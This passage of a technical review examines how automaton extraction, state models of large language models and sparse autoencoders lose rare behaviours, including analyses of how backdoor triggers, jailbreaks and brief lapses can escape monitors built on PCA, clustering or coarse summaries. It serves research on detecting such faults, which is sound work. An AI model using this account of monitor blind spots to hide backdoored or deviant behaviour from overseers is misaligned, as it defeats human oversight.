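Schellhammer and colleagues concluded that removing rare transitions causes minimal loss of performance. This is true on their measure, but without those transitions the automaton makes the same guess at a tenth of the text, whatever the network does. Their score also compares the automaton with the text instead of the network, so it can't show whether the network did anything unusual at those steps.

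The network itself may also represent rare inputs less clearly. In a smaller version with two hidden values, Schellhammer and colleagues found well-separated clusters for frequent categories such as nouns and verbs, but overlapping clusters for rarer ones such as conjunctions (1% of the text) and adjectives (4%). A better clustering method can't fully fix this, because the activations are harder to tell apart.

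Wang and colleagues later adopted the rule from Schellhammer's group, and *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022) also uses a majority vote among successors in its k-means baseline. Natural language has such large vocabularies that many transitions never occur in the sample, so *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages* (2022) generates extra sentences to fill some of the gaps.

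*Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposes using an extracted automaton as the standard for checking a network when nobody knows the true rule. Pruning could help here. If it removed the network's rare errors from the automaton, the automaton could be a better standard than a faithful one, because every error would show up as a disagreement between the two. Finding the disagreement would still require running the network on an input that triggers the error.

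### High agreement with the wrong automaton

In their 2017 experiments, Wang and colleagues also extracted incorrect automata from two networks with nine hidden values, which they had trained to 100% test accuracy on grammars 3 and 4. These automata still classified 93% and 98% of the test strings correctly, and they made fewer and fewer mistakes as the strings got longer.

The test had become easier because these grammars reject nearly all long strings; the automata hadn't improved. Grammar 4 accepts only strings that avoid three 0s in a row, and by calculation only about 6 in 100 million strings of length 200 do. An automaton that rejected everything would therefore score almost perfectly on random strings of that length, even though it had lost every state that leads to acceptance.

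Extraction that stops at an agreement threshold can miss rare behaviour. In *Inducing Regular Grammars Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, Cohen, Caciularu and colleagues (2017) increase *k* until the automaton agrees with the network on more than 99% of validation strings, so the automaton can lack any behaviour that affects less than 1% of them. On a simplified English grammar, the resulting automaton was 99.6% accurate but accepted "The the boy stands". They treat this as the network's mistake and suggest retraining it on such sentences. But they also report that the network reached 100% accuracy on its data, so some of the automaton's errors may come from the extraction instead.

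Wang and colleagues came close to testing rare behaviour directly in a 2018 paper. They flipped the labels of four training strings, trained several kinds of network on the altered data, and measured *fidelity*, the share of test strings on which the network and its automaton agree. For most networks, fidelity was between 0.89 and 1.00. For one type it fell to 0.69 on grammar 4 and 0.40 on grammar 7, although the network was at least 99% accurate. Even a fidelity of 0.99 doesn't show whether the automaton copied the network's treatment of the four altered strings, because agreement on those strings would have to be reported separately.

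### Splitting a region when a conflict appears

Weiss and colleagues search for inputs on which the automaton is wrong, instead of relying on a fixed partition and a sample of ordinary strings. Their method builds on L\*, which tests single strings with *membership queries* and checks a proposed automaton against the network with *equivalence queries*. A string on which the automaton and the network differ is a *counterexample*.

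Nobody can answer equivalence queries exactly for networks in general, so Weiss and colleagues compare the automaton with a second summary, which divides the network's hidden states into regions. They start with one region that contains every state, then explore the automaton and the regions in parallel, one symbol at a time.

Suppose the network recognizes balanced parentheses, and the strings "(" and "((" lead to the same region but to different states of the automaton. To resolve this conflict, the algorithm looks for an ending that separates the two states. Here a single ")" is enough, because the automaton accepts "()" and rejects "(()". The algorithm then runs both strings through the network. If the network's output differs from the automaton's on either string, that string is a genuine counterexample. If the outputs match on both, the region has merged two hidden states that lead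 to different behaviour, so the algorithm splits it.

The algorithm makes the split by fitting a classifier that draws a curved boundary around the new hidden state, separating it from the earlier ones. Each split of this kind adds exactly one region. A single pair of strings can cause such a split, so unlike a k-means centre, a region doesn't have to account for any minimum share of the data.

If the method starts from one region, it can stop too early, with a tiny automaton that happens to match a coarse partition. To reduce this risk, Weiss and colleagues supply one accepted and one rejected string at the start and make the first split along ten dimensions at once. Of 54 runs on randomly generated languages, 36 recovered exactly the language the network was trained on, and one still stopped at a poor two-state automaton.

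### Balanced parentheses and email addresses

The most informative experiment uses balanced parentheses mixed with the letters a to z. No finite automaton can handle unlimited nesting, so the experiment tests how many levels an extracted one can handle. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM, two types of recurrent network, to 100% accuracy on about 44,600 strings each, with nesting up to 11 levels deep. They then ran L\* for up to 400 seconds, answering its equivalence queries with either their own method or random strings.

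| Network | Source of counterexamples | Agreement with the network on its training set | Deepest nesting handled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Splitting regions | 99.98% | 8 |
| GRU | Random strings | 87.12% | 2 |
| LSTM | Splitting regions | 99.98% | 8 |
| LSTM | Random strings | 94.19% | 3 |

Each counterexample added one more level of nesting to the automaton. For the GRU, region splitting produced ten counterexamples, each within about 11 seconds. Random sampling produced two, and the second took 33 seconds. Deep nesting almost never arises by chance; of the 482 million possible strings of length 6, exactly one is balanced and nested three levels deep.

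But deep nesting was common in the networks' training data, where more than half the strings were balanced. The automata built from random strings have low scores in the table only because Weiss and colleagues tested them on that data. The same automata would have scored close to 100% on random strings.

Even the best result, the automaton from region splitting, tracks nesting only up to 8 levels, although the training set includes nesting up to 11. It still disagrees with the network on only about 9 of the 44,600 strings. The deepest levels must be very rare in the data, so an automaton can miss them entirely and still reach 99.98% agreement.

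The search also found an unbalanced string, its second-to-last counterexample, that the GRU accepts even though it had classified all its training strings correctly. Random sampling found no such string. K-means, with up to 100 clusters fitted to hidden states from the training set, only roughly matched the rule to a depth of 3 and also accepted some unbalanced strings.

The two methods differed more on another LSTM, trained to recognize simple email addresses. This network had 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, region splitting showed that it accepted "25.net", "2hs.net" and "5x.nem", none of which has an @ sign. Random sampling found nothing in 400 seconds beyond the example that Weiss and colleagues had supplied.

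K-means with up to 100 clusters gave an automaton that rejects every string, even though half the strings used to fit it were valid addresses. A possible reason is that accepting states were rare in the data used for clustering. The network should accept only at the end of a complete address, and the addresses Weiss and colleagues generated are about 17 characters long on average, so roughly 3% of the recorded hidden states should be accepting.

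The grid failed in a different way. With two intervals per dimension, it couldn't finish a complete automaton within 1,000 seconds for any of the networks trained on regular languages. The partial automata often had more than 60,000 states but covered almost no strings of length 1,000. They were often more than 99% accurate on the strings they covered. Weiss and colleagues suspect that this accuracy may mean little, since even their smallest networks had 2<sup>50</sup> cells and each activation may have had its own cell. A state with its own cell is still missing from the summary if the search never reaches it.

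### What a directed search can miss

Weiss and colleagues don't claim their method is complete. Even when the automaton and the regions match perfectly, the network may differ from both. One reason is that the search extends strings only from the first hidden state that lands in each region. Suppose a network misbehaves after a certain ten-character trigger. The search will assemble that trigger only if the partial triggers keep reaching new regions or causing conflicts. Parentheses suit the method because each additional one changes which endings are acceptable. But if the first nine characters of the trigger barely affect the hidden state, nothing leads the search to continue along that path.

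The method also works poorly on complicated networks. L\* treats every irregularity as part of the language, so the automaton can grow beyond 30,000 states unless a limit on time or size stops it. The paper reports that whenever a network has failed to learn its language properly, the method quickly finds several misclassified strings, builds a large automaton and times out. On the email network, the last automaton before the time limit had 134 states, and its accuracy on the training set was close to chance. An analyst would get real examples of bad behaviour but no usable summary of the network.

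Weiss and colleagues write that such networks are "annoyingly frequent", even among networks with perfect scores on large test sets. They also cite a number-normalization network by Gorman and Sproat that made no errors on 2.2 million development samples but made occasional errors, at a rate below one in 10,000, on a separate test set of 240,000 samples.

The search depends on being able to run new strings through the network. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) instead presents a method that learns from a fixed set of recorded runs and can handle very large or even infinite sets of input symbols. Such a method can't search for counterexamples, so a rare behaviour must already be in the recordings for the method to capture it.

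### When a common state can't be recovered

A summary may miss a state for reasons other than rarity. Abdullah X (2026) tested this in *Markovian Circuit Tracing* with *hidden Markov models*, random processes that move among hidden states with fixed probabilities and emit a visible symbol at each step. The researcher knows the hidden states and the probabilities exactly. X trained small transformers on a process with four hidden states and six symbols until their next-symbol predictions were close to the best possible.

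X then clustered the activations into four groups with k-means, matched each group to a hidden state using labels, and estimated the transition probabilities between groups on new sequences. The experiment had three levels of *observability*, or how much a symbol reveals about the hidden state behind it. The first hidden state emits its most likely symbol 78% of the time at the easy level but only 24% of the time at the hard level. The numbers below measure divergence from the true transition probabilities, so zero is a perfect match. Randomly shuffled group labels show the divergence to expect from a summary with no information about the order of states.

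| Observability | Trained network | Untrained network | SAE on trained network | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.117 | 0.379 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.258 | 0.355 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.416 | 0.367 |

At the easy level, k-means recovered the transitions fairly well, but it did almost as well on an untrained network. The hidden state can be inferred so well from the symbols alone that even a network with random weights preserves the pattern. Training clearly improved recovery only at the medium level. At the hard level, recovery was no better than with shuffled labels, although the network still predicted almost as well as possible. The network probably represents how likely each state is, without forming four separate regions for k-means to find.

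Swapping activations between sequences led to the same conclusion. At the easy level, swapping in an activation from a different group changed the network's output far more than swapping in one from the same group. At the hard level, the two kinds of swap had nearly the same effect.

The SAE made little difference at the easy level and made recovery worse at the other levels. It had only 128 latents, and X trained it for two passes over fewer than 20,000 activations, so this result is weak evidence about the large SAEs that researchers fit to language models.

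The experiment's score would suit a study of rare states because it gives each hidden state's outgoing transitions equal weight, so an error on the rarest state counts as much as an error on the most common one. But no state in the experiment is very rare. The least common one fills about 9.5% of positions in the long run, as calculated from the transition probabilities. X also repeated the experiment with different probabilities, under which each of the four states fills about a quarter of positions, and recovery again became worse as the symbols became less informative. The states disappeared from the summary because the symbols gave too little information about them.

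## State models of language networks and agents

The networks in the previous section read small alphabets, and a researcher could compare each extracted automaton with the rule behind the data. A network that sorts news titles reads tens of thousands of different words, and nobody knows the correct automaton for it. Most combinations of abstract state and word never occur in the data used to build the summary, so the summary lacks transitions even before anyone prunes it.

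### Missing rows

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured how much damage this does. They extract *weighted automata*, which record how probable each transition is. Every word σ has a matrix with a row for each abstract state the network may be in and a column for each state it may move to. If $T_\sigma[i,j]$ counts how often the word moved the network from state *i* to state *j*, the matrix entry is

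$$E_\sigma[i,j] = \frac{T_\sigma[i,j]}{\sum_k T_\sigma[i,k]}$$

The matrix can keep a rare transition as a small probability, whereas keeping only the most frequent successor would delete it. But if the word never occurs while the network is in state *i*, the denominator is zero and the matrix has a *missing row*.

The abstract states come from k-means clustering of the network's output probabilities after each word. A network may still give its usual output after processing half of a trigger phrase, even though its hidden state has changed, and in that case these clusters can't reveal the change.

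To estimate how common missing rows are, Wei and colleagues use Zipf's law, by which the *i*-th most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. In a text of *N* words with a vocabulary of *m*, the median word then occurs about

$$\frac{2N}{m \ln m}$$

times. Their news-title dataset has 205,927 words and a vocabulary of 20,317, so the median word occurs about twice. They used 40 abstract states, and a word that occurs twice can fill at most two of its 40 rows.

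The same law also limits how many rows each word can fill. The *i*-th most common word occurs about *N*/(*i* ln *m*) times, and it can't fill more rows than that. Only about 519 words occur at least 40 times, so the matrices for the other 97% of the vocabulary must be incomplete. At least 88% of rows are missing across the whole vocabulary, and at least 93% would be missing with 80 abstract states.

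Wei and colleagues compare three ways to fill a missing row. The simplest is to use zeros, but the automaton processes a sentence by multiplying the matrices of its words, so a row of zeros wipes out any weight on that state. Another is to make every successor equally likely. Their own method borrows from other states:

$$E_\sigma[i,j] = \beta\, \frac{\sum_k e^{-d(i,k)}\, T_\sigma[k,j]}{\sum_l \sum_k e^{-d(i,k)}\, T_\sigma[k,l]} + (1-\beta)\,\delta_{ij}$$

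Here *d*(*i*,*k*) is the distance between the centres of two states, and δ<sub>*ij*</sub> is 1 if *i* = *j* and 0 otherwise. With probability β, the automaton follows the word's transitions from other states, with more weight on nearby states. Otherwise it stays in its current state.

The table shows how often the automaton and the network chose the same class on test data, with 40 abstract states for the news titles, 20 for the comments, and β = 0.3.

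| Filling for missing rows | News titles (seven topics) | Comments (toxic or not) |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 26% | 57% |
| Equal probabilities | 60% | 86% |
| Borrowed from nearby states | 80% | 91% |

As the number of clusters rose from 10 to 50, agreement fell steadily for the first two methods. More clusters can separate a rare state from its neighbours, but they also spread the same observations over more rows. Agreement fell much less with borrowing. When Wei and colleagues also made the automaton more likely to stay in its current state and added sentences with synonyms or blanked-out words, agreement reached 84% and 94%.

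Borrowing works well on average, but it assumes that a word does much the same thing in similar states. In an example from Wei and colleagues, a word has occurred in states 1 and 2 but never in state 3, and the method gives state 3 the row (0.15, 0.35, 0.5). If the word has an unusual effect only in state 3, the automaton will predict the ordinary effect. The finished matrix also doesn't show which rows are guesses, so an analyst has to keep the table of counts to identify them.

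Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction*, deliberately accept some loss. They remark that people understand complex systems by leaving out low-probability cases, and they let the user choose how closely the automaton must agree with the network. A lower target gives fewer states. On real datasets, average agreement was over 90%, compared with below 60% for an earlier kind of deterministic automaton. Any behaviour rarer than the permitted error can disappear, as with the agreement threshold that Cohen and colleagues used.

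### State models of large language models

*LUNA* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to language models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. For one token, the 32 blocks of Llama-7b produce 131,072 numbers, far too many for a grid. LUNA therefore starts with *principal component analysis* (PCA), which keeps only the few directions in which the activations vary most. It then divides the reduced space into grid cells or clusters, which serve as the abstract states, and estimates the probability of each transition between them.

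To detect false answers, LUNA gives each abstract state the average truthfulness of the answers that passed through it, then averages these values over the tokens of a new answer. A rare bad activation that shares a state with many good ones therefore gets a good score. To detect adversarial or oddly styled inputs, LUNA averages the transition probabilities along the text's path through the states, so it treats an unusual path as suspicious even if nobody has labelled it.

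Song and colleagues tried 180 settings on each of ten combinations of model and task. They measured detection by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random abnormal case above a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Depending on the task, normal and abnormal cases differed significantly in 20% to 64% of the settings. Among those settings, the mean AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70 and the best from 0.65 to 0.90. These figures somewhat overstate detection performance, because the means leave out settings without a significant difference and the best setting is known only after the test.

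For adversarial text, the five best settings on each of the two models tested all used grids. The best one for Alpaca-7b had more than 10 billion cells, but the dataset had only 11,484 texts, so nearly all the cells must have been empty. Very fine grids are the most likely to give an odd activation its own cell, and they did best on this task, the one where the score depends on how unusual a path is.

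*Polling Hallucinations in Large Language Models via State Transition Dynamics* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a similar tool, PoLLMgraph, for detecting false answers. By default, it keeps 1,024 components and sorts activations into 250 abstract states. It then fits a hidden Markov model with 100 hidden states and uses labelled answers to learn which hidden states accompany false answers. With Gaussian mixture clustering, the AUC was 0.83 to 0.88 on the TruthfulQA benchmark and 0.71 to 0.74 on HaluEval. A plain Markov chain on the same clusters scored 0.71 to 0.73 on TruthfulQA. LUNA's results favour plain chains, which were used in all of the top five settings for every task, so it isn't clear which transition model is better.

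PoLLMgraph's mistakes show why an unusual state is not necessarily a bad one. It classified the false claim "Barack Obama was born in Kenya" as factual, but flagged true answers about eating watermelon seeds and about Napoleon's height. Zhu and colleagues suggest that unusual combinations of words trigger these false alarms.

Finer summaries generally improved detection. PoLLMgraph's AUC rose with the number of abstract states, and with the number of components up to about 1,024. In LUNA, more components made the state model fit the data better and left fewer unseen states in the test data, but also made small changes in an activation more likely to move it to another abstract state.

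These results show that coarse summaries lose information about falsehood, but falsehood isn't rare in the benchmarks. TruthfulQA's questions are designed to draw out false answers, and HaluEval pairs each question with one true and one false answer. Zhu and colleagues came closer to testing the problem of missing data when they withheld some kinds of question. When the labelled examples covered only a quarter of TruthfulQA's categories, the AUC for Alpaca-13B fell from 0.85 to 0.73.

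### What PCA can remove

PCA can lose a rare state before any clustering begins. Suppose that ordinary activations have variance σ² along some direction, and that a state with share *p* shifts them by *D* along it. The total variance in that direction is

$$\sigma^2 + p(1-p)D^2$$

If activations in this direction are uncorrelated with those in other directions, PCA keeps this direction only if this total exceeds the variance of the weakest retained component. If that component has variance 1, σ² is 0.1 and *D* is 10, the state has to make up about 0.9% of the data, roughly seven times the break-even share in the earlier k-means example with the same *D*.

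In the refund network, the odd requests add only about 0.0000006 to an ordinary variance of 0.0025, so PCA keeps the third dimension only if ordinary requests vary enough in it. If PCA drops that dimension, the odd requests become indistinguishable from the ordinary ones, and no number of clusters can separate them.

Grids make this loss more likely because they can handle only a few dimensions. LUNA's grids keep between 3 and 10 principal components, while its clusterings keep between 512 and 2,048. PCA can still preserve a rare state that shifts activations very far, because the state's contribution to the variance grows with the square of the distance. But PCA would discard a backdoor or a brief lapse that changes activations only slightly, in a direction where they hardly vary on ordinary text.

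### Treating empty cells as a signal

Song and colleagues regard few unseen states in the test data as a sign of a good state model, whereas Du, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Cruiser*, treat unseen states as places to look for faults. Their tool, DeepCruiser, tests speech-recognition networks by running training recordings through the network and marking the grid cells that the activations visit. The remaining cells form the *corner-case region*. One of the tool's measures is the share of corner-case cells near the visited region that a set of tests reaches.

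Du and colleagues applied this to DeepSpeech, a Mozilla speech-recognition system, reducing its hidden state from 2,048 values to three components. With 10 intervals per component, the sampled training data visited 553 of 1,000 cells. With 100 intervals, it visited 263,106 of a million, leaving about 74% empty.

They then made 10,000 altered versions of 100 recordings that the network had transcribed perfectly, for example by adding noise or changing the speed. Versions whose activations fell in different cells from the original's tended to have more transcription errors, and the correlation was clearer with finer grids. The strength of the distortion may explain part of this correlation, since a stronger distortion could both change the activations more and make the speech harder to recognize.

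DeepCruiser also searched for new tests by altering recordings and keeping those that reached additional cells. In 12 hours, it raised coverage on the finest grid from 5.5% to 28.4%. This experiment counted only cells that the training data had visited, and Du and colleagues left the measure for the corner-case region to future work. The idea that empty cells reveal faults is plausible, but their paper did not test it.

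For example, suppose a monitor on the refund network flags every activation whose third number is at least 0.4. A grid with ten intervals per dimension keeps this region separate. Ordinary requests average 0.2 on this number, with a standard deviation of 0.05, so about 3 in 100,000 of them are flagged. If the odd requests average 0.45 with the same standard deviation, about 84% of them are flagged. With refund requests making up half the traffic, roughly one in three flagged inputs would be a real error, compared with one in 100,000 inputs overall.

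This requires a third dimension that PCA hasn't removed and grid cells of a suitable size. If the cells are too small, almost every input lands in a new one and the signal becomes useless. The standard Good-Turing estimate can reveal this problem in advance. The chance that the next activation lands in a new cell is about the number of cells visited exactly once, divided by the number of activations recorded.

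K-means has no empty cells to watch, but an analyst who records each activation's distance to its centre can still notice an outlier.

### Detection without discretizing

Zhu and colleagues also compared PoLLMgraph with classifiers that use activations directly. With 10% of TruthfulQA labelled, PoLLMgraph had an AUC of 0.85 on Alpaca-13B, against 0.67 for a small neural classifier. With 75% labelled, the AUCs were 0.89 and 0.84. So discretization didn't prevent good detection, and it seems to have helped most when labels were scarce. But the classifier used only the last token's activation, while PoLLMgraph tracked activations across the whole answer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discretizing.

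In *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) select the layers where normal and abnormal inputs differ most and train a five-layer classifier on the raw activations there. They call this approach *hidden-state forensics*. A lighter version reduces each selected layer to a single number, the count of neurons above a threshold. The approach averaged 97% accuracy on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), 92% on backdoors and 83% on hallucinations.

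The lighter version is a severe summary, but it often did nearly as well as the full version. On Llama-3.1-8B, both versions caught every prompt from one jailbreak method. But with a quarter of the layers selected, the lighter version caught only 76% of prompts from another method, COLD-Attack, while the full version caught all of them. The counts lost information that the raw activations still contained, but only for some attacks.

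The backdoor test most resembles the refund network, because a phrase such as "BadMagic" switches the behaviour on, but Zhou and colleagues trained the detector on equal numbers of labelled examples with and without the trigger, which requires knowing the trigger in advance. In the jailbreak test, the full version of the detector for Llama-2-7b wrongly flagged 1% of normal queries. If attacks were as rare as one query in 100,000, that rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms for each attack caught.

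### Extracting machines from agents

An agent trained by reinforcement learning may use a recurrent network to remember what has happened so far. Koul and colleagues introduced *quantized bottleneck networks*, which turn this memory into discrete states. According to *A²* (Lu and Liu, 2019), the method trains small autoencoders to compress the agent's hidden states and observations into codes with a limited set of values, and then to rebuild the originals from those codes. The codes become the states and input symbols of a *Moore machine*, an automaton whose current state determines its action. *A²* reports that Koul and colleagues could describe the policy for each Atari game they studied with fewer than 34 states.

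Because the codes are inside the network, a researcher can run the agent with its discretized memory and measure how much its performance drops. This drop is a more direct check than reconstruction error, though it is still an average.

Lu and Liu extend the method to an underwater platform that has to hold its position against forces stronger than its thrusters. They fine-tune the codes for observations and controls by reinforcement learning, which makes the codes most precise for the states that a well-controlled platform visits. The codes are therefore likely to be least precise for states where control has already gone wrong.

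The resulting machine was too large to understand, so Lu and Liu pruned it. They counted how many environments, each with its own pattern of disturbances, led the platform to each state. They removed states that occurred in only one environment, reasoning that these don't matter to the other environments. They then connected any remaining states that had been linked by a path through removed ones.

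The smaller machine showed that in about 70% of test episodes, the controller cycled among a few key states in which its thrust was at or near the limit. Lu and Liu suggest that this kind of machine might also help with debugging and detecting abnormalities, but their pruning rule works against that use. A fault that only one kind of disturbance provokes may have its own states. The rule deletes these states even if the platform spends thousands of steps in them, because it counts the environments in which a state appears instead of the visits to it.

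## Sparse autoencoders tested on synthetic data with known features

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a language model, so researchers studying a real model can't count the features an SAE missed. With synthetic data, they choose the features first, build activations from them, and then check which ones the SAE recovers. The Tomita grammars offer the same advantage for extracted automata.

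### Activations built from 16,384 features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a standard test of this kind. Each activation has 768 numbers and is a sum of features:

$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{16{,}384} c_i\, \mathbf{d}_i$$

Here **d**<sub>*i*</sub> is the fixed, unit-length direction of feature *i*, *c<sub>i</sub>* is the feature's strength (zero when the feature is inactive), and **b** is a constant offset. There are too many directions for all of them to be perpendicular in 768 dimensions. On average, a feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical.

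The most common feature fires at 40% of positions and the rarest at 0.05%, or one in 2,000. On average, about 34 features are active in each activation. The rare features are nearly as strong as the common ones, with a mean strength of about 4 compared with 5.

The features also depend on each other. Two-thirds of them form 128 trees, in which a child feature such as "golden retriever" can fire only when its parent, "dog", does, and only one child of each parent can fire at a time. These rules would make the children rarer than intended, so the generator raises their chance of being sampled. This adjustment is approximate, so the final frequencies can differ somewhat from the specified ones. Weak random correlations also link features across the trees.

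Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend an SAE with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because they expect SAEs for real language models to also have fewer latents than there are true features. They train on 200 million activations. Even the rarest feature appears about 100,000 times, so a lack of examples would not explain an SAE missing it.

### Measuring directions and detection

To measure how well an SAE recovers directions, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso pair latents with features one to one, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity. The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) is the average similarity of the pairs:

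$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j)} \left| \mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{d}_i \right|$$

*L* is the number of latents, *N* the number of features, and **w**<sub>*j*</sub> the dictionary entry of latent *j*, scaled to length 1. A perfect dictionary scores 1, and a random one scores somewhat above zero because even a random direction has a similarity of about 0.15 with the nearest of 16,384 features.

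A latent can have the right direction and still fire at the wrong times, so they also measure detection. Precision *P* is the share of a latent's firings at which its feature is really present, and recall *R* is the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent catches. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If a feature occurs at 100 positions and its latent fires at 80 of them and at 120 others, precision is 0.4, recall is 0.8 and F1 is 0.53.

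At the recommended width, both scores measure the quality of the latents the SAE has and don't count the features it misses. The MCC averages over 4,096 pairs and leaves out the other 12,288 features, while F1 averages over latents.

### Good reconstruction without good recovery

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared five SAE designs. The standard SAE uses a sparsity penalty. *JumpReLU* gives each latent a learned threshold. *BatchTopK* keeps the largest firing strengths across a whole batch, so the number of active latents can vary between activations. *Matryoshka* SAEs are trained to reconstruct each activation from only the first 128 latents, then the first 512, and so on, which pushes general concepts into the early latents. *Matching Pursuit* picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before picking the next.

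Matryoshka SAEs were best at recovering directions and detecting features, although their reconstructions were poor. Matching Pursuit had the best reconstructions but did badly at both tasks. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, which made them overlap more, Matching Pursuit's reconstructions improved while its recovery got worse. They think Matching Pursuit exploits accidental overlaps by fitting whatever is left of an activation with any latent that happens to point the right way.

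Correlated features can also make reconstruction a misleading measure of feature detection. Stronger correlations generally raised explained variance but slightly lowered detection, which fits earlier findings that SAEs merge frequently co-occurring features into one latent.

The best F1 for the SAEs was about 0.88. Linear probes trained on the same kind of activations averaged 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contain information that the SAEs failed to extract. Unlike the SAEs, the probes had labels for every feature.

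A shortage of latents may explain part of this gap. An SAE with too few latents can reduce its squared error by combining features that should be separate into one latent. To find out how much of the gap comes from learning, researchers need an SAE with enough latents for every feature.

### One latent for every feature

Vafaii and colleagues ran that test in October 2026, using 16,384 latents for the 16,384 features. At this width, the MCC covers every feature. They also paired latents with features one to one to compute the F1 scores, and reported a separate average for the rarest quarter of the features.

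The paper's own method, BeFOND, treats each latent as either on or off and infers iteratively which ones are on. When one latent accounts for part of the activation, overlapping latents become less likely to be switched on. BeFOND learns its dictionary with the natural gradient, which in theory learns rare features as fast as common ones. "Mean-field" in the table is a baseline that also infers iteratively but learns its dictionary with Adam. The scores are averages over three runs.

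| Method | MCC | F1, all features | F1, rarest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 0.898 | 0.970 | 0.952 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.813 | 0.783 | 0.824 |
| Mean-field | 0.784 | 0.848 | 0.726 |
| Standard SAE | 0.651 | 0.641 | 0.524 |
| Matryoshka | 0.583 | 0.546 | 0.405 |
| BatchTopK | 0.536 | 0.445 | 0.298 |
| JumpReLU | 0.483 | 0.326 | 0.187 |

All these dictionaries had the same width and were trained on about 200 million activations, but their scores on rare features range from 0.19 to 0.95. Having a latent for every feature is therefore not enough to score well on rare ones. Some latents in the weaker SAEs never fired.

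In tests by the same group, the ranking of the baselines also changed with width. With 4,096 latents, Matryoshka had an MCC of 0.76 and Matching Pursuit 0.71. With 16,384, Matryoshka fell well behind. The SAE design that scores best on well-matched features alone can therefore do badly once rare features are included.

But these low scores depend partly on training settings. Vafaii and colleagues retrained three of the designs once each with better settings. F1 on the rarest quarter rose from 0.41 to 0.85 for Matryoshka, from 0.19 to 0.73 for JumpReLU and from 0.30 to 0.59 for BatchTopK, without more latents or data. The new settings changed how many latents could be active and how the learning rate fell, and included ways to put idle latents to use. Because these changes were made together, the comparison can't show which mattered most.

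BeFOND differs from the baselines in both inference and learning, so the table alone doesn't show that the natural gradient made the difference. Vafaii and colleagues give better evidence in a separate comparison, where they kept BeFOND's kind of inference but trained the dictionary with ordinary gradients. After 100,000 updates, this version had a lower F1 on the rarest quarter than the 0.28 the full method reached after 1,000. They tuned the versions separately, so some of the gap may come from other settings.

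The synthetic data also suit BeFOND, because its latents are either on or off and the strength of a typical feature in the data varies by only a little over 10% around its mean. Vafaii and colleagues also switched off an option that makes a child feature's strength depend on its parent's. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made feature strengths vary much more, detection got worse for every SAE they tried, but they did not test BeFOND. BeFOND also takes about 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK in the current implementation.

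The rarest quarter of features may be easier for an SAE than expected. They all lie outside the trees, judging by the specified frequencies, so they have no parents or competing siblings that the SAE could mix them up with. This could explain why Matching Pursuit and the retrained Matryoshka SAE scored higher on the rarest quarter than on all features together.

### When an SAE explains the variance but misses the features

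The synthetic experiments in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026) include much rarer features but use a smaller and simpler model. The model has 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active, matching the data. A feature counts as recovered if at least one latent has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

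In one version of the synthetic data, every feature fires at the same frequency, one position in 160. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200.

All features were equally common, so rarity can't explain this failure. Overlap between features may be part of the reason. A random feature in this model has a calculated cosine similarity of about 0.36 with its nearest neighbour, more than twice that in SynthSAEBench. With so many overlapping directions, an SAE can rebuild activations fairly well from the wrong ones.

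The one exception was the TopK SAE, which recovered 99.9% of the features. It allows exactly 20 active latents for each activation, and the paper suggests that this strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions than the softer limits in the other designs.

In the other version, frequencies range from about 6% down to about three in a million. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. The frequencies are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so if each SAE recovered exactly the most common features, the rarest one TopK recovered would have a frequency of roughly one in 1,100, and the rarest one the others recovered roughly one in 35.

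The rarest feature in SynthSAEBench fires at one position in 2,000, and about half the features in this model are rarer than that. The good results for rare features in SynthSAEBench are therefore weak evidence about the frequencies at which even TopK failed. The two models also differ in size, overlap and training, so the cutoffs could be quite different in other models.

The same paper then tested whether standard scores on real activations can reveal such a failure by comparing ordinary SAEs with versions in which part of the SAE stayed at or near its random starting values. In the most successful version, every dictionary entry had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, such an entry has practically no chance of matching a particular feature chosen in advance.

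On Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, this restricted SAE explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for an ordinary SAE. In another test, a language model describes what each latent responds to, and a separate copy of the model uses that description to predict which texts activate the latent. The restricted SAE scored 0.88 and the ordinary one 0.90. On a test of editing single facts, the restricted SAE scored 0.73 and the ordinary one 0.72.

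The paper's claim that the random versions match ordinary SAEs is a little too strong. Across several models and designs, ordinary SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were also significantly better at finding a concept with one latent in 21 of 30 comparisons, and at editing in 20 of 30. But the gaps are small enough that a good score doesn't prove an SAE has found the model's own features, whether rare or common.

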